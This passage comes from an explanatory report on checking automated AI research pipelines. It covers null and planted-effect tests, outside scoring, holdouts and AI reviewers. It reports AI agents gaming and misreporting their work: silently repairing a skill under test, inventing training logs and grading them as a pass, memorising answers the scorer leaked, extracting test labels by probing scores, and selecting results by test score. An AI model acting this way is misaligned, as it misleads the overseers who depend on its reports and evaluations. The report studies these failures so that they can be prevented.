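Korkmaz used 9,000 simulated medical datasets to test how well noise exposes different leaks. In a third of them, the outcome was random, so any score above chance had to come from a leak or luck. The table shows the share of these random-outcome datasets in which the fast shuffle test found a score above chance.

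| Leak added to the data | 100 records | 250 to 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% to 9% |
| Average outcome for the same person | 85% | 100% |
| Average outcome for the same batch | 89% | 100% |
| A noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% |
| A future value of a biomarker | 9% | 6% to 9% |

The noise test flagged the future biomarker about as often as it flagged clean data, because the outcome was random and a biomarker can only help if it is related to the outcome. The test catches the trading strategy because the leaked input is what the strategy has to predict. Metamorphic tests are better for leaks that depend on a real pattern, which the noise test will miss.

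The code that compares two models needs a null test too. *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly swaps the models' names on each benchmark question, so that no real difference remains. On four benchmarks, its method declared at least one false difference in 5% to 7% of 200 trials, consistent with its intended rate of 5%.

The same idea can test an agent's judgement. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times after shuffling every column, with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming the columns. They counted a yes as trustworthy only if the answers on the real data averaged above 50 and overlapped little with those on the shuffled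 data.

Five datasets passed both tests. Another five failed both, because the agent's average answer was no. On the last, about California schools, the average was 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those on noise. A single run could have produced a yes on any of the 11. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking the agent for its confidence helped little, because on shuffled data its stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.18 with how the repeated runs turned out.

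Few agents seem to run a control with no signal, such as random labels, unless prompted. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that studies by agents often lack an explicit null. At least one benchmark, *TruthInsightBench* (2026), now gives points for including such a control.

### Planting an effect of known size

Null tests can't show whether a pipeline detects real effects, because a pipeline that rejects everything passes them all. Testing this requires adding a known effect to the data and checking that the pipeline detects it.

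One quick check of accuracy code is to correct 20 of a model's wrong predictions on a set of 1,000 test examples. The accuracy should rise by exactly two percentage points. A similar check for GPU timing is to add an operation that keeps the GPU busy for 5 milliseconds. If the measured time hardly changes, the timer is stopping too early or timing the wrong queue.

In October 2026, Zheng's *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* used planted effects to test the strict rules that trading researchers apply before accepting a strategy. In the main simulation, each search had 322 days of data and 40 strategies, five of which had a real advantage. Zheng compared two methods. One accepted the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio, and the other, the gate, accepted a strategy only if it passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. Zheng repeated this 400 times at each signal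 strength, measured by the t-value that a real strategy would typically reach.

| Planted return per year | Typical t-value | False choices without the gate | Searches in which the gate accepted anything | False choices among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20% | 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40% | 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 81% | 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the search without the gate chose a real strategy 76% of the time and a false one 24%. The gate accepted about 19 strategies in 400 searches, all of them real. If it had accepted the search's choices at random, the chance of all 19 being real would have been about 0.5%, so the gate was better than chance at separating real strategies from false ones. But it also rejected well over 90% of the real strategies the search found. In the third row, it rejected about two fifths of the real strategies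 to avoid an error rate of 1%.

The results for the weakest signal are much less clear. Of the few strategies the gate accepted, 40% were false, although Zheng concludes that the gate eliminates false discoveries when signals are weak. The gate looks far better next to a control that accepted the search's choices at random, which was wrong 100% of the time. But the control draws on the same choices as the search, so its long-run error rate must be 59%, and the 40% and 100% figures both come from only about seven accepted strategies.

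The planted strategies also exposed a fault in the gate. At first, Zheng calculated the tests from each strategy's total return, in a simulation where the market had a daily standard deviation of about 2.1% and the strategies' own returns had one of 0.7%. The market's movements made the total about three times as noisy, which reduced a t-value of 4.0 to about 1.3, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real strategy. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gate accepted a real strategy in 98% of searches with planted effects of the same strength. Without planted effects, this fault would have looked like a shortage of good strategies. The 53 trading searches described earlier leave the same doubt about whether the gate was faulty or good strategies were scarce.

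A planted effect has to resemble what the search is meant to find. When Zheng added the advantage to some of 29 real funds instead, the search was right every time without the gate, because the funds moved so closely together that the improved ones stood out.

Planting an effect does not expose leakage, because a leaky pipeline may find the planted effect too. The full version of the check also requires repeated searches. A full search cost $1.80 in one of the earlier trading experiments, so 20 planted searches would cost $36 at that rate. For an agent that trains large models, even one search could be too expensive.

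### Copies across the split

No test example should also appear in the training data. You can find exact copies in minutes by converting every example to a standard form, computing a short fingerprint of each, and looking for matches. This check would have exposed the repeated samples in the Duke cancer data.

The search has to cover everything the code loads. AIRA2's agents downloaded their extra training examples during the run, so comparing only the files they were given would have found nothing. The search also can't check a downloaded model's training data unless the model's maker has published it.

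Checking for near-copies requires choosing a similarity threshold. Korkmaz compared 2,015 ovarian tumour samples from 14 studies and counted pairs with a similarity above 0.995. Even when each study was tested separately, 21,435 pairs had one sample in the training data and the other in the test data. Korkmaz suggests these are probably repeated measurements or almost identical profiles. But that is about 21 matches per sample, which seems too many for repeated measurements of the same patients. The threshold was more likely too loose for data in which all samples look much alike.

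### A published baseline and a second implementation

Running a published method through the agent's scoring code should give roughly the published score. This check would catch the log-loss bug, as well as a baseline that the agent had trained with poor settings. If the scores differ, *PRAISE* recommends comparing the training and evaluation scripts with the original code. The check usually takes one training run, plus the time to find the original settings.

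Checking against a baseline can miss small errors, because two correct measurements of a model that is right 80% of the time, each on a different set of 1,000 examples, can easily differ by three percentage points. It also can't reveal a mistake that was present in the baseline's original evaluation, or a leak that benefits only the agent's new candidate.

Writing the code a second time is more thorough. For a metric, this takes minutes. One can average −ln p for the outcomes that occurred in ten examples and compare the result with the program's. For a whole pipeline, it can take days. Gençay rewrote a human trader's strategy in a new system as a network of 84 connected steps. Before looking at any profits, Gençay compared the network's four buy and sell conditions with a reference version at every point in the price history and found no mismatches. Comparing intermediate results like these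 is better than comparing final scores, which can agree by accident.

A second version may repeat the first one's mistakes if it is written from the first one's code or by the same language model. The versions can also share a wrong assumption, as the three brain-imaging packages did.

When two versions of a pipeline give different scores, the gap can include more than the bug's effect. On the ovarian data, Korkmaz compared a careful pipeline (AUC 0.610) with a deliberately leaky one (0.810). Changing one thing at a time showed that the leaked features accounted for only 0.093 of the 0.200 difference. Another 0.072 came from a different gene selection method and 0.035 from a different data split.

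### The checks against the bugs

In this table, E marks a result from an experiment or a recorded case, and R marks one that rests on reasoning alone.

| Check | Log-loss of 0.0 | Next day's return in the inputs | Test examples in the training data | Leftover or invalid GPU memory | Selection luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions or a do-nothing kernel | Yes (E) | No (R) | No (R) | Leftover only (R) | No (R) |
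| Plausible limits | Yes (R) | If extreme (E) | Perfect scores only (R) | If extreme (E) | No (R) |
| Metamorphic tests | With the right change (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Swapped order, cleared memory, identical reruns | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) |
| New seeds | No (R) | No (R) | No (E) | No (R) | Yes (R) |
| Shuffled labels | Yes (R) | Not if the features already exist (R) | Only if copies share a label (R) | Does not apply | If the search is rerun (E) |
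| Noise through the whole pipeline | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Only if the noise keeps the copies (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) |
| Planted effect | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Shows what a correction costs (E) |
| Search for copies | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Does not apply | No (R) |
| Published baseline | Yes (R) | Only if it shares the leak (R) | Only if it shares the leak (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
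| Second implementation | Yes (R) | If written from the method, not the code (R) | Only with new data (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) |

Most of the entries are based on reasoning, because hardly anyone has run a full set of checks against a full set of known bugs. A team can do this on a small scale by putting the three bugs into its own pipeline and confirming that the checks meant to catch them fail. This would also reveal any broken check that passes everything.

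### An order to run them in

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If four independent statistical checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound pipeline will fail at least one about 19% of the time, so a failed check is a reason to read the code but doesn't prove there is a bug.

1. Compare every score with its plausible limits. This takes no extra computing.
2. Before the search, and after any change to the scoring code, score constant and random predictions or a do-nothing kernel. Recalculate the metric by hand on ten examples at the same time.
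3. Run the metamorphic tests whenever the scoring code changes, and again on each new best candidate. They take seconds once somebody has written them.
4. For each new best kernel, swap the order, clear the memory and repeat the run. This adds a few evaluations.
5. Search for copies once per dataset, then again in everything the winning code loads.
6. Reproduce a published baseline before the search starts, at the cost of about one training run.
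7. Retrain each important winner from new seeds. Eight runs each of the old and new versions would take 80 minutes in autoresearch.
8. Shuffle the labels and rerun the pipeline on the final candidate. About 20 shuffles will show a large shift in the average, but a p-value of 0.005 needs at least 199.
9. Run the whole search on noise, and then with a planted effect. Each run costs as much as the original search, or about a night for 100 autoresearch experiments.
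10. Have somebody rebuild the full pipeline from the written method, if the result is important enough to justify days of work.

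## Should the agent be allowed to write or run its own scoring code?

An agent that controls its scoring code can skip any of these checks, misread the result, or change the code after passing. Several recent systems therefore score results with a program that the agent cannot edit.

One reason not to let agents write their own scoring code is that they often write it badly. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), coding agents wrote evaluation code for 20 other agents. Depending on the set-up, 35% to 75% of the evaluations judged answers by searching for words from a fixed list. A system with more guidance reduced the share to 20%. Code like this can run as intended and still measure the wrong thing, because it would accept "this is not safe" as a match for "safe".

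If an outside program computes the score, errors in the agent's own scoring code, such as the log-loss bug, cannot mislead the search.

### How AIRA2 scores its agents

AIRA2's protocol, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues call Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works like this:

1. Before the search, a program randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final winner. The competition's own test set stays separate.
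2. The agent receives the training data with its labels and can run any experiments it likes on them.
3. When the agent submits a solution, the program runs it in a separate container and scores it on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
4. When the search ends, the program chooses the solution that scores best on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

Using the same search data for every candidate makes comparisons less noisy. If two models are each right 80% of the time and are scored on separate sets of 1,000 examples, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If they are scored on the same 1,000 examples and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points.

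The protocol withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training, even for AIRA2's final model. The rival systems in the comparison could train on all of it.

### What the ablation can separate

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the protocol by comparing agents with and without it. Without it, agents chose their own validation data and computed and reported their own scores. Both versions attempted 30 machine-learning competitions. The table gives their average percentile rank, the percentage of other entrants that the agent would have beaten.

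| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own scoring | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the differences between its table's figures are 15.0 and 19.7. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Both sets of gains are large compared with the standard error of each difference, which is about 5.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent.

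Earlier researchers found that agents' test results got worse when a search ran longer, and blamed overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead attribute the decline to evaluation noise. They think agents that keep changing their validation data eventually get a split that gives a high score by luck, and the search then follows that false signal.

To test this, they chose the winner from AIRA2's searches once with the search data and once with the unseen 10%. If the search had overfitted, choosing with the search data should have given noticeably worse test results over time. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving with both methods. Choosing with the test set, which no real user could do, would have gained only about four more points.

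This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit much to data whose labels it could not see. It is weaker evidence about the earlier systems, because their agents could see the validation labels and fit their solutions to them directly.

The ablation cannot separate the causes either, because it changes several things at once:

- who computes the score
- whether all candidates face the same data
- whether the agent can see the labels
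- whether the final choice uses fresh data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention that bugs like the log-loss error also ruined some searches, but do not count them. If such a bug lowered a run's percentile rank from 72 to 22, it would have to affect 30% of runs to explain the whole 15-point difference at 24 hours. That seems high for one kind of bug, but a mixture of bugs, noise and overfitting could easily produce the same difference.

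Two more versions of the experiment would help to separate these sources of damage. One would show the damage from bugs and gaming by having agents write their own scoring code but use a single fixed split. The other would show the damage from changing splits by having an outside program do the scoring but draw a new split for every candidate.

Most of the 72-hour gain from outside scoring was already there after three hours, when the searches had had little time to overfit. Without outside scoring, the average rank barely changed between 24 and 72 hours, so in the table the long searches seem to have stopped improving rather than gotten worse.

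### Passing a test by repairing what it tests

An agent can also get a false pass by changing the thing it is supposed to evaluate. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nvidia in which an agent had to test a developer's new version of a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent to do a task. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry without reporting it and ran the skill again. It then wrote assertions, statements that the output had to satisfy, and found that the output satisfied all of them.

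The assertions may all have been true of the repaired skill, but users would have received the broken one. Anand and colleagues distinguish between whether a skill works the first time without changes and whether the agent eventually gets the right output. If the agent is good at debugging, getting the right output is little evidence that the skill worked unchanged. A research agent could make a similar mistake if it fixes a data-processing error while testing a new method, then compares the result with a baseline that ran before the fix. It would credit the method with the whole gain, including any part that came from the fix.

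AEVAL makes three changes to prevent this. The system writes the assertions before anyone sees an output. A separate agent grades the run using only the request, the record of the run, the output files and the assertions. Any assertion that became true only because of a repair counts as a failure.

Anand and colleagues evaluated a skill whose instructions contained the wrong command names, such as "segment_train" where the software expected "train". When an ordinary agent was the evaluator, it made a repair without reporting it, and the skill passed every assertion. With AEVAL, the report listed three initial errors and two repairs, and the skill failed the assertion that the names worked without modification.

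They also found that agents invented training logs when a GPU cluster was unreachable, then graded them as a pass. An instruction not to simulate output stopped this in their tests, though they acknowledge a capable agent could ignore it. They report individual cases rather than error rates, so we know the separation can catch this kind of false pass, but not how often it misses one.

### Fixed scorers that gave away the answers

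Making the scoring code read-only does not help if the agent can get the answers from it. In July 2026, Askarbekuly reported an experiment in which agents wrote software to identify Quran verses in error-filled transcripts of recitations and match each part of the transcript to its verse. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts, and neither could edit the scoring code or the data.

Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code and 2.0 for a program that did nothing. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. The agents developed their software on the same recordings used to score it. Whenever a program made a mistake, the scorer printed the correct verse numbers, and the instructions did not forbid using them.

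Askarbekuly then held back 107 of the 258 recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told the agents about the hidden recordings and isolated each run from the others. The memorised verse numbers disappeared. Because all four changes came together, the experiment does not show which one was responsible.

Codex had memorised answers, but it had also found a good general method. On the hidden recordings in the second experiment, its average error in naming and dividing verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Its first score mostly exaggerated a real improvement, and a researcher who discarded everything Codex had written would have lost that improvement.

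The isolation was necessary because an early Codex run in the second experiment had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Askarbekuly discarded that run.

An agent can sometimes work out the test labels from scores alone. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents at Anthropic looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents had no access to the true labels, but they could send predictions to a remote program that returned a score. According to The Decoder, one agent worked out test labels by trying different answers and checking the scores that came back. Anthropic has since confirmed that Claude could extract labels this way.

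On yes-or-no questions, an agent can work out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and resubmitting. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. With 1,000 questions and an exact score, about 1,000 extra submissions would reveal every label.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked as a defence only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. AIRA2's search data could in principle leak in the same way, since its agents also see a score for each submission. The final 10% is safer because the agents never see a score on it.

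A later Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had stricter rules. Agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception in language models. A separate program scored the trained models and kept one benchmark hidden. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before seeing any result, and the system froze the description so that the agent could not revise it afterwards.

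The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Returning the stored score for an identical submission would stop this, but an agent could get around it with a trivial edit.

### Proposals without code

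*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, November 2026) describes a system for trading research that restricts the agent much more. The language model writes no code. It fills in a short form in JSON, a plain-text data format, with a hypothesis and a reason for it. The hypothesis specifies when to trade, a condition built from approved measurements such as the return since the market opened, and one of two approved kinds of option trade. Fixed code then simulates the trade and determines whether it passes.

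An earlier version of the system let the model write Python programs, which ran in a restricted environment but could still do things the scoring code wasn't designed to handle. The form allows only proposals that the scoring code can already score.

A search, which Zhang calls a campaign, has four stages:

1. The system fixes the dates, costs, number of trials and pass marks. Changing any of them later starts a new campaign.
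2. The model proposes ideas, and the system tests them on the earliest data. It refuses near-copies, so 50 trials means 50 different ideas.
3. At most three ideas that pass every test go on to a later period of data.
4. If one passes again, the system stops and waits for explicit instructions to open the holdout. It first writes a permanent receipt, so even a crash uses up the holdout.

Zhang calls the tests gates, and an idea must pass all of them, so a very high profit cannot make up for failing one. The idea must make money on average after costs, and still do so when costs are assumed to be higher. The lower bound on its average weekly profit must be above zero, and it must have traded often enough. Zhang's system can finish without accepting any idea, whereas AIRA2 always selects a candidate.

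Having many gates gives a false impression of safety when the scoring code is wrong. All the profit figures come from the same simulated trades, so a bug that inflates the profits from those trades can let an idea pass every gate.

The system records every proposal, refusal, crash and result in a ledger that makes tampering visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If H is the function, the fingerprint of record i is

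hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so editing or deleting an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Anyone who controlled the whole file could recalculate the later fingerprints, so a copy of the latest one needs to be kept where the agent cannot write. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a system for managing AI-assisted research, similarly keeps its ledger outside the agent's session so that an agent that makes a claim cannot rewrite the record of it.

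A complete ledger supplies the number of trials that corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio need.

### Opening the holdout once

Zhang's clearest example is a rule that the language model found in its thirteenth run. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the rule sold options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The trade earned a premium unless the fund fell too far by the end of the day. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the first set of data and 3.34 on the second, and it passed every gate on both. On the holdout, the ratio was 0.26, the average profit per trade was about 90% lower, and the rule lost money in one half of the period. The system rejected the rule because it failed one of the nine gates.

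Selection luck is a likely explanation, especially if the twelve earlier runs used the same data. But the holdout covered only six months. If the figures are annual Sharpe ratios, the standard error is about 1.4, and the result is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from −2.5 to 3.0. The holdout stopped Zhang from reporting an unconfirmed success, but it did not show that the rule was worthless.

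The system had saved the rule's exact specification in a temporary location, and the specification was missing when it was time to open the holdout. Zhang rebuilt it and checked that it reproduced the first Sharpe ratio to six decimal places before looking at the holdout. The system now saves the specification with the ledger.

Two other projects used their holdout data only once. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapted Karpathy's loop to search for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth. The agent ran 661 experiments in three searches, using data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, so the agent had no holdout file to find. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve models that predict how molecules behave in the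 body, then scored the selected versions on test labels that were never read during the search.

| Search | Improvement during the search | Improvement on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, first search | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| Forecasts, second search | 49.0% | 18.9% |
| Forecasts, third search | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Molecules, changes to the model | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Molecules, extra data from outside | 2.2% | −1.9% |

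The forecast figures measure the reduction in error compared with a simple average of the forecasts. The molecule rows show the two clearest failures Ning and colleagues found, each on a different benchmark. When they used the validation data to choose the best type of change for each property, the average holdout gains on their three benchmarks ranged from 1.1% to 4.2%.

Every gain in the table shrank, but the second forecasting method still beat all the standard ones Shin tested. With only 36 quarters of holdout data, even that result was not statistically significant. Shin also warns that the language model's training data may have included information about those years.

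A holdout loses its value once its result influences the next attempt. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system designed to keep held-out results out of the agent's memory and later decisions. If anybody uses those results to guide a revision, the revised version needs fresh held-out data. Under this rule, a crash caused by a trivial bug could waste six months of data in trading.

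### What the gates missed

Zhang lists several errors that the system did not catch at first. In one campaign, the system tested 138 hypotheses about bets on the price of bitcoin on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on yes-or-no outcomes. Only one passed, and it used the trading volume from the same period it was predicting, which nobody could have known when placing the bet. A form that allows only approved measurements would not have prevented this error if that volume had been on the approved list. The system no longer counts such results as evidence.

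Other errors came from the baseline. A strategy using options on the S&P 500 index passed every validation gate with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the general rise in the market. In another campaign, four of 232 simple rules passed the first stage. Some bought after a 20-day fall in prices and others after a 20-day rise. Because opposite conditions both passed, the profits probably came from holding the funds while they were rising rather than from the timing of the purchases. The three rules that went on to validation all failed there.

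Zhang added a check or a written rule after each discovery. Much of the fixed scorer's reliability therefore came from a person continuing to look for its mistakes.

Two findings from about two dozen campaigns met the standards Zhang set in advance. As with Gençay's 53 searches, the system may also have rejected real effects. Some campaigns used older versions of the system, so their results do not test the JSON form on its own.

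### The case for letting the agent do it

Outside scoring requires somebody to define success before the research begins. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a coding agent can run a test suite, but no equivalent program exists to check whether the science has improved. Developers use substitutes, such as whether the agent finished the task or its code passes its tests. An agent can pass all of these checks and still produce wrong research. For example, a correctly written metric will pass its tests even if somebody applies it to the wrong data.

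In open-ended work, inventing the measurement is often part of the research. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which gave up its own false findings, had to design its own experiments and analyses. To write an outside program that could score that work, someone would first have had to answer much of what the agent was trying to find out.

Fixed scoring also keeps people involved. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), the agent can change how a model trains but not the criteria for judging it, so the system cannot run entirely unattended. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that the main bottleneck in automated alignment research is shifting from carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations.

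Restrictions on proposals can exclude good ideas too. Zhang accepts that the system cannot test anything outside its small vocabulary until somebody extends the trusted code. Ning and colleagues give a rough measure of how much improvement restrictions can prevent. On one benchmark of four molecular properties, an agent that could freely edit the model's code achieved a holdout gain of 4.2%, while a standard automated tool that searched a fixed menu of settings gained 0.6% with the same number of trials. Wen and colleagues found in early experiments that prescribing the agents' workflow often made their results worse.

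The agent in Ning and colleagues' comparison could rewrite the model as it liked, but it did not control its own scoring. A separate evaluator kept the test labels. The experiment is a good argument against restricting proposals to a fixed form, but it doesn't support letting the agent score its own work.

A stronger objection is that the outside scorer may be wrong, as it was for Sakana AI's GPU kernels. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports the same problem with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs through repeated search. Some mathematical problems require a function that is positive everywhere, but a scorer may check only a finite set of points. A function that is positive at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 could then pass despite being negative at 0.05. AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited such gaps.

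Agents can help find these faults if they can see enough of the scoring. In the recitation study, Claude Code and Codex independently flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled, and a person checked it and corrected the label. The agents could not have identified the example if they had seen only a total score. This is a reason to let agents read the scoring code and the training labels while hiding the test labels.

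An agent can also write the scoring code without running it. It could draft the code before the search, and somebody could then test the draft with constant predictions, shuffled labels and planted effects before freezing it. During the search, the agent could still run its own quick experiments, as AIRA2's agents do, while scores from the frozen code determined which candidates survived. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect future agents to prepare the data splits as well, which people now do once for each task. None of these studies compares frozen scoring code written by an agent with scoring code written by people, so it is unclear how much human work this approach would save.

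If the agent later found a fault in the frozen code, it could report the fault and let someone else decide whether to change the code. After any correction, the earlier candidates would have to be rescored, since the best one may have been rejected because of the fault. Shin's system makes rescoring possible by saving every version of the agent's program, including rejected ones.

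## Can other AI agents find the bugs?

People audited AIRA2's 11 apparent records by reading all the code behind them. No person could do that for every candidate in a long search, but a second agent could do it cheaply. How many bugs it finds depends on whether it sees only the finished paper or also the code, the logs and a working copy of the experiment.

### What the paper alone reveals

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen it in training. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a model that had learned the rule could score only about 80% or 70%.

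In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had used a small sample of the data it was given, or generated its own, rather than training on the test data. Its papers did not always mention this, so someone who read only the paper could see an excellent score without knowing what data it was based on.

Both systems also used test scores to decide which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five finished experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist-v2 picked that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

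They then asked whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. For each kind they collected 200 projects, half of them faulty. When the two systems had not produced enough faulty examples, the researchers planted some. To plant leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, logs and code | False alarms with all three |
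|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. For leakage, this is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. The logs and code were also provided together, so the table does not show which helped more. Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four faults, but the benchmark row gives only about 0.002, which is still good evidence of a difference.

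Newer models have long since replaced all the models in this study, so 74% is weak evidence of how well a current reviewer would do. Reviewers that see only the paper will probably keep failing for longer, because even a much better model cannot find a fault that left no trace in the text.

### Reading the code and running it

In a much larger experiment in 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that one laboratory's agents founded a journal, with agents as referees and editor.

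Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore almost no help in telling whether a draft was broken. A test that used only the broken drafts would have missed this and shown a respectable detection rate of 69%.

When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

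- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

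A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, though nobody could tell which ones would until the scripts ran. Minor criticisms did so in 24 of 120 cases.

Maier concludes that agents find mistakes reliably only when the code runs. But the editor found the three gaps by reading code, and Maier describes no trial comparing reviewers who read the code with reviewers who ran it on the same drafts. Reading can also work well when the question is narrow. *Protocol Validity and the Benchmark Trust Gap* (2026) describes HackDetect, a tool in which a language model reads the records of an agent's work and decides whether the agent got credit by using leaked answers or hidden files. The model cannot run anything. On 53 hand-labelled records, 94% of its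 flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the actual cases.

A reviewer who reruns the code can still miss a scoring bug if they only repeat the original experiment. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of papers by Google's research agent. The audit reruns the code to confirm every reported number, looks for reward hacking, and compares the written method with the code line by line. The rerun would expose invented numbers, but it would miss the log-loss bug because the code would return 0.0 again.

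Human research has the same problem. *No. 034*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026), summarises a World Bank team's audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. Of these articles, 85% were computationally reproducible, but 26 contained substantive coding errors. At most 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least nine of the 26 gave the same wrong answer when rerun. To find such errors, a reviewer has to run a new test, such as scoring a constant prediction or a set of shuffled labels.

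### Finding 99% of known errors

Reviewers have improved very quickly on one benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had AI write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of government policies. To check them, they drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and measured each reviewer's recall, the share of known errors it detects. In the main test, each paper had a single error.

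Recall, the share of errors found, was about 30% eighteen months before the report. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall can't be judged without a false-alarm rate, because a verifier that objected to everything would have a recall of 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of objections that are correct, with an earlier model, Codex 5.5. They also found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, which matters for research agents because a model that repeats its mistakes will often leave several bugs in the same code. The verifiers' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding when a person could skip the check.

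The best model's high score does not mean that other models will find errors as well. Torres describes a November 2026 benchmark with 357 errors deliberately inserted into real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Detection rates differed by 50 percentage points across three leading models given the same papers and prompts.

Errors that nobody planted may be harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 91 errors in published papers that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Models also rarely found the same errors when they reviewed the papers again. The o3 result dates from about the same time as CRED's 30%, so published errors may not have been much harder to find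 than planted ones then. Current models would surely do better on the published errors, but CRED's 99% does not show by how much.

Errors in policy papers also probably don't resemble bugs in scoring code. A wrong number in a paper often contradicts something else, such as a table or the source data. In the log-loss case, the code's output, the log and any paper based on them would all have shown 0.0. A reviewer who knew the Python libraries well could still have found that bug by reading the code. The agent that trained on its test set would have been harder to catch, because the reviewer would have had to know where the task's builders got their test examples.

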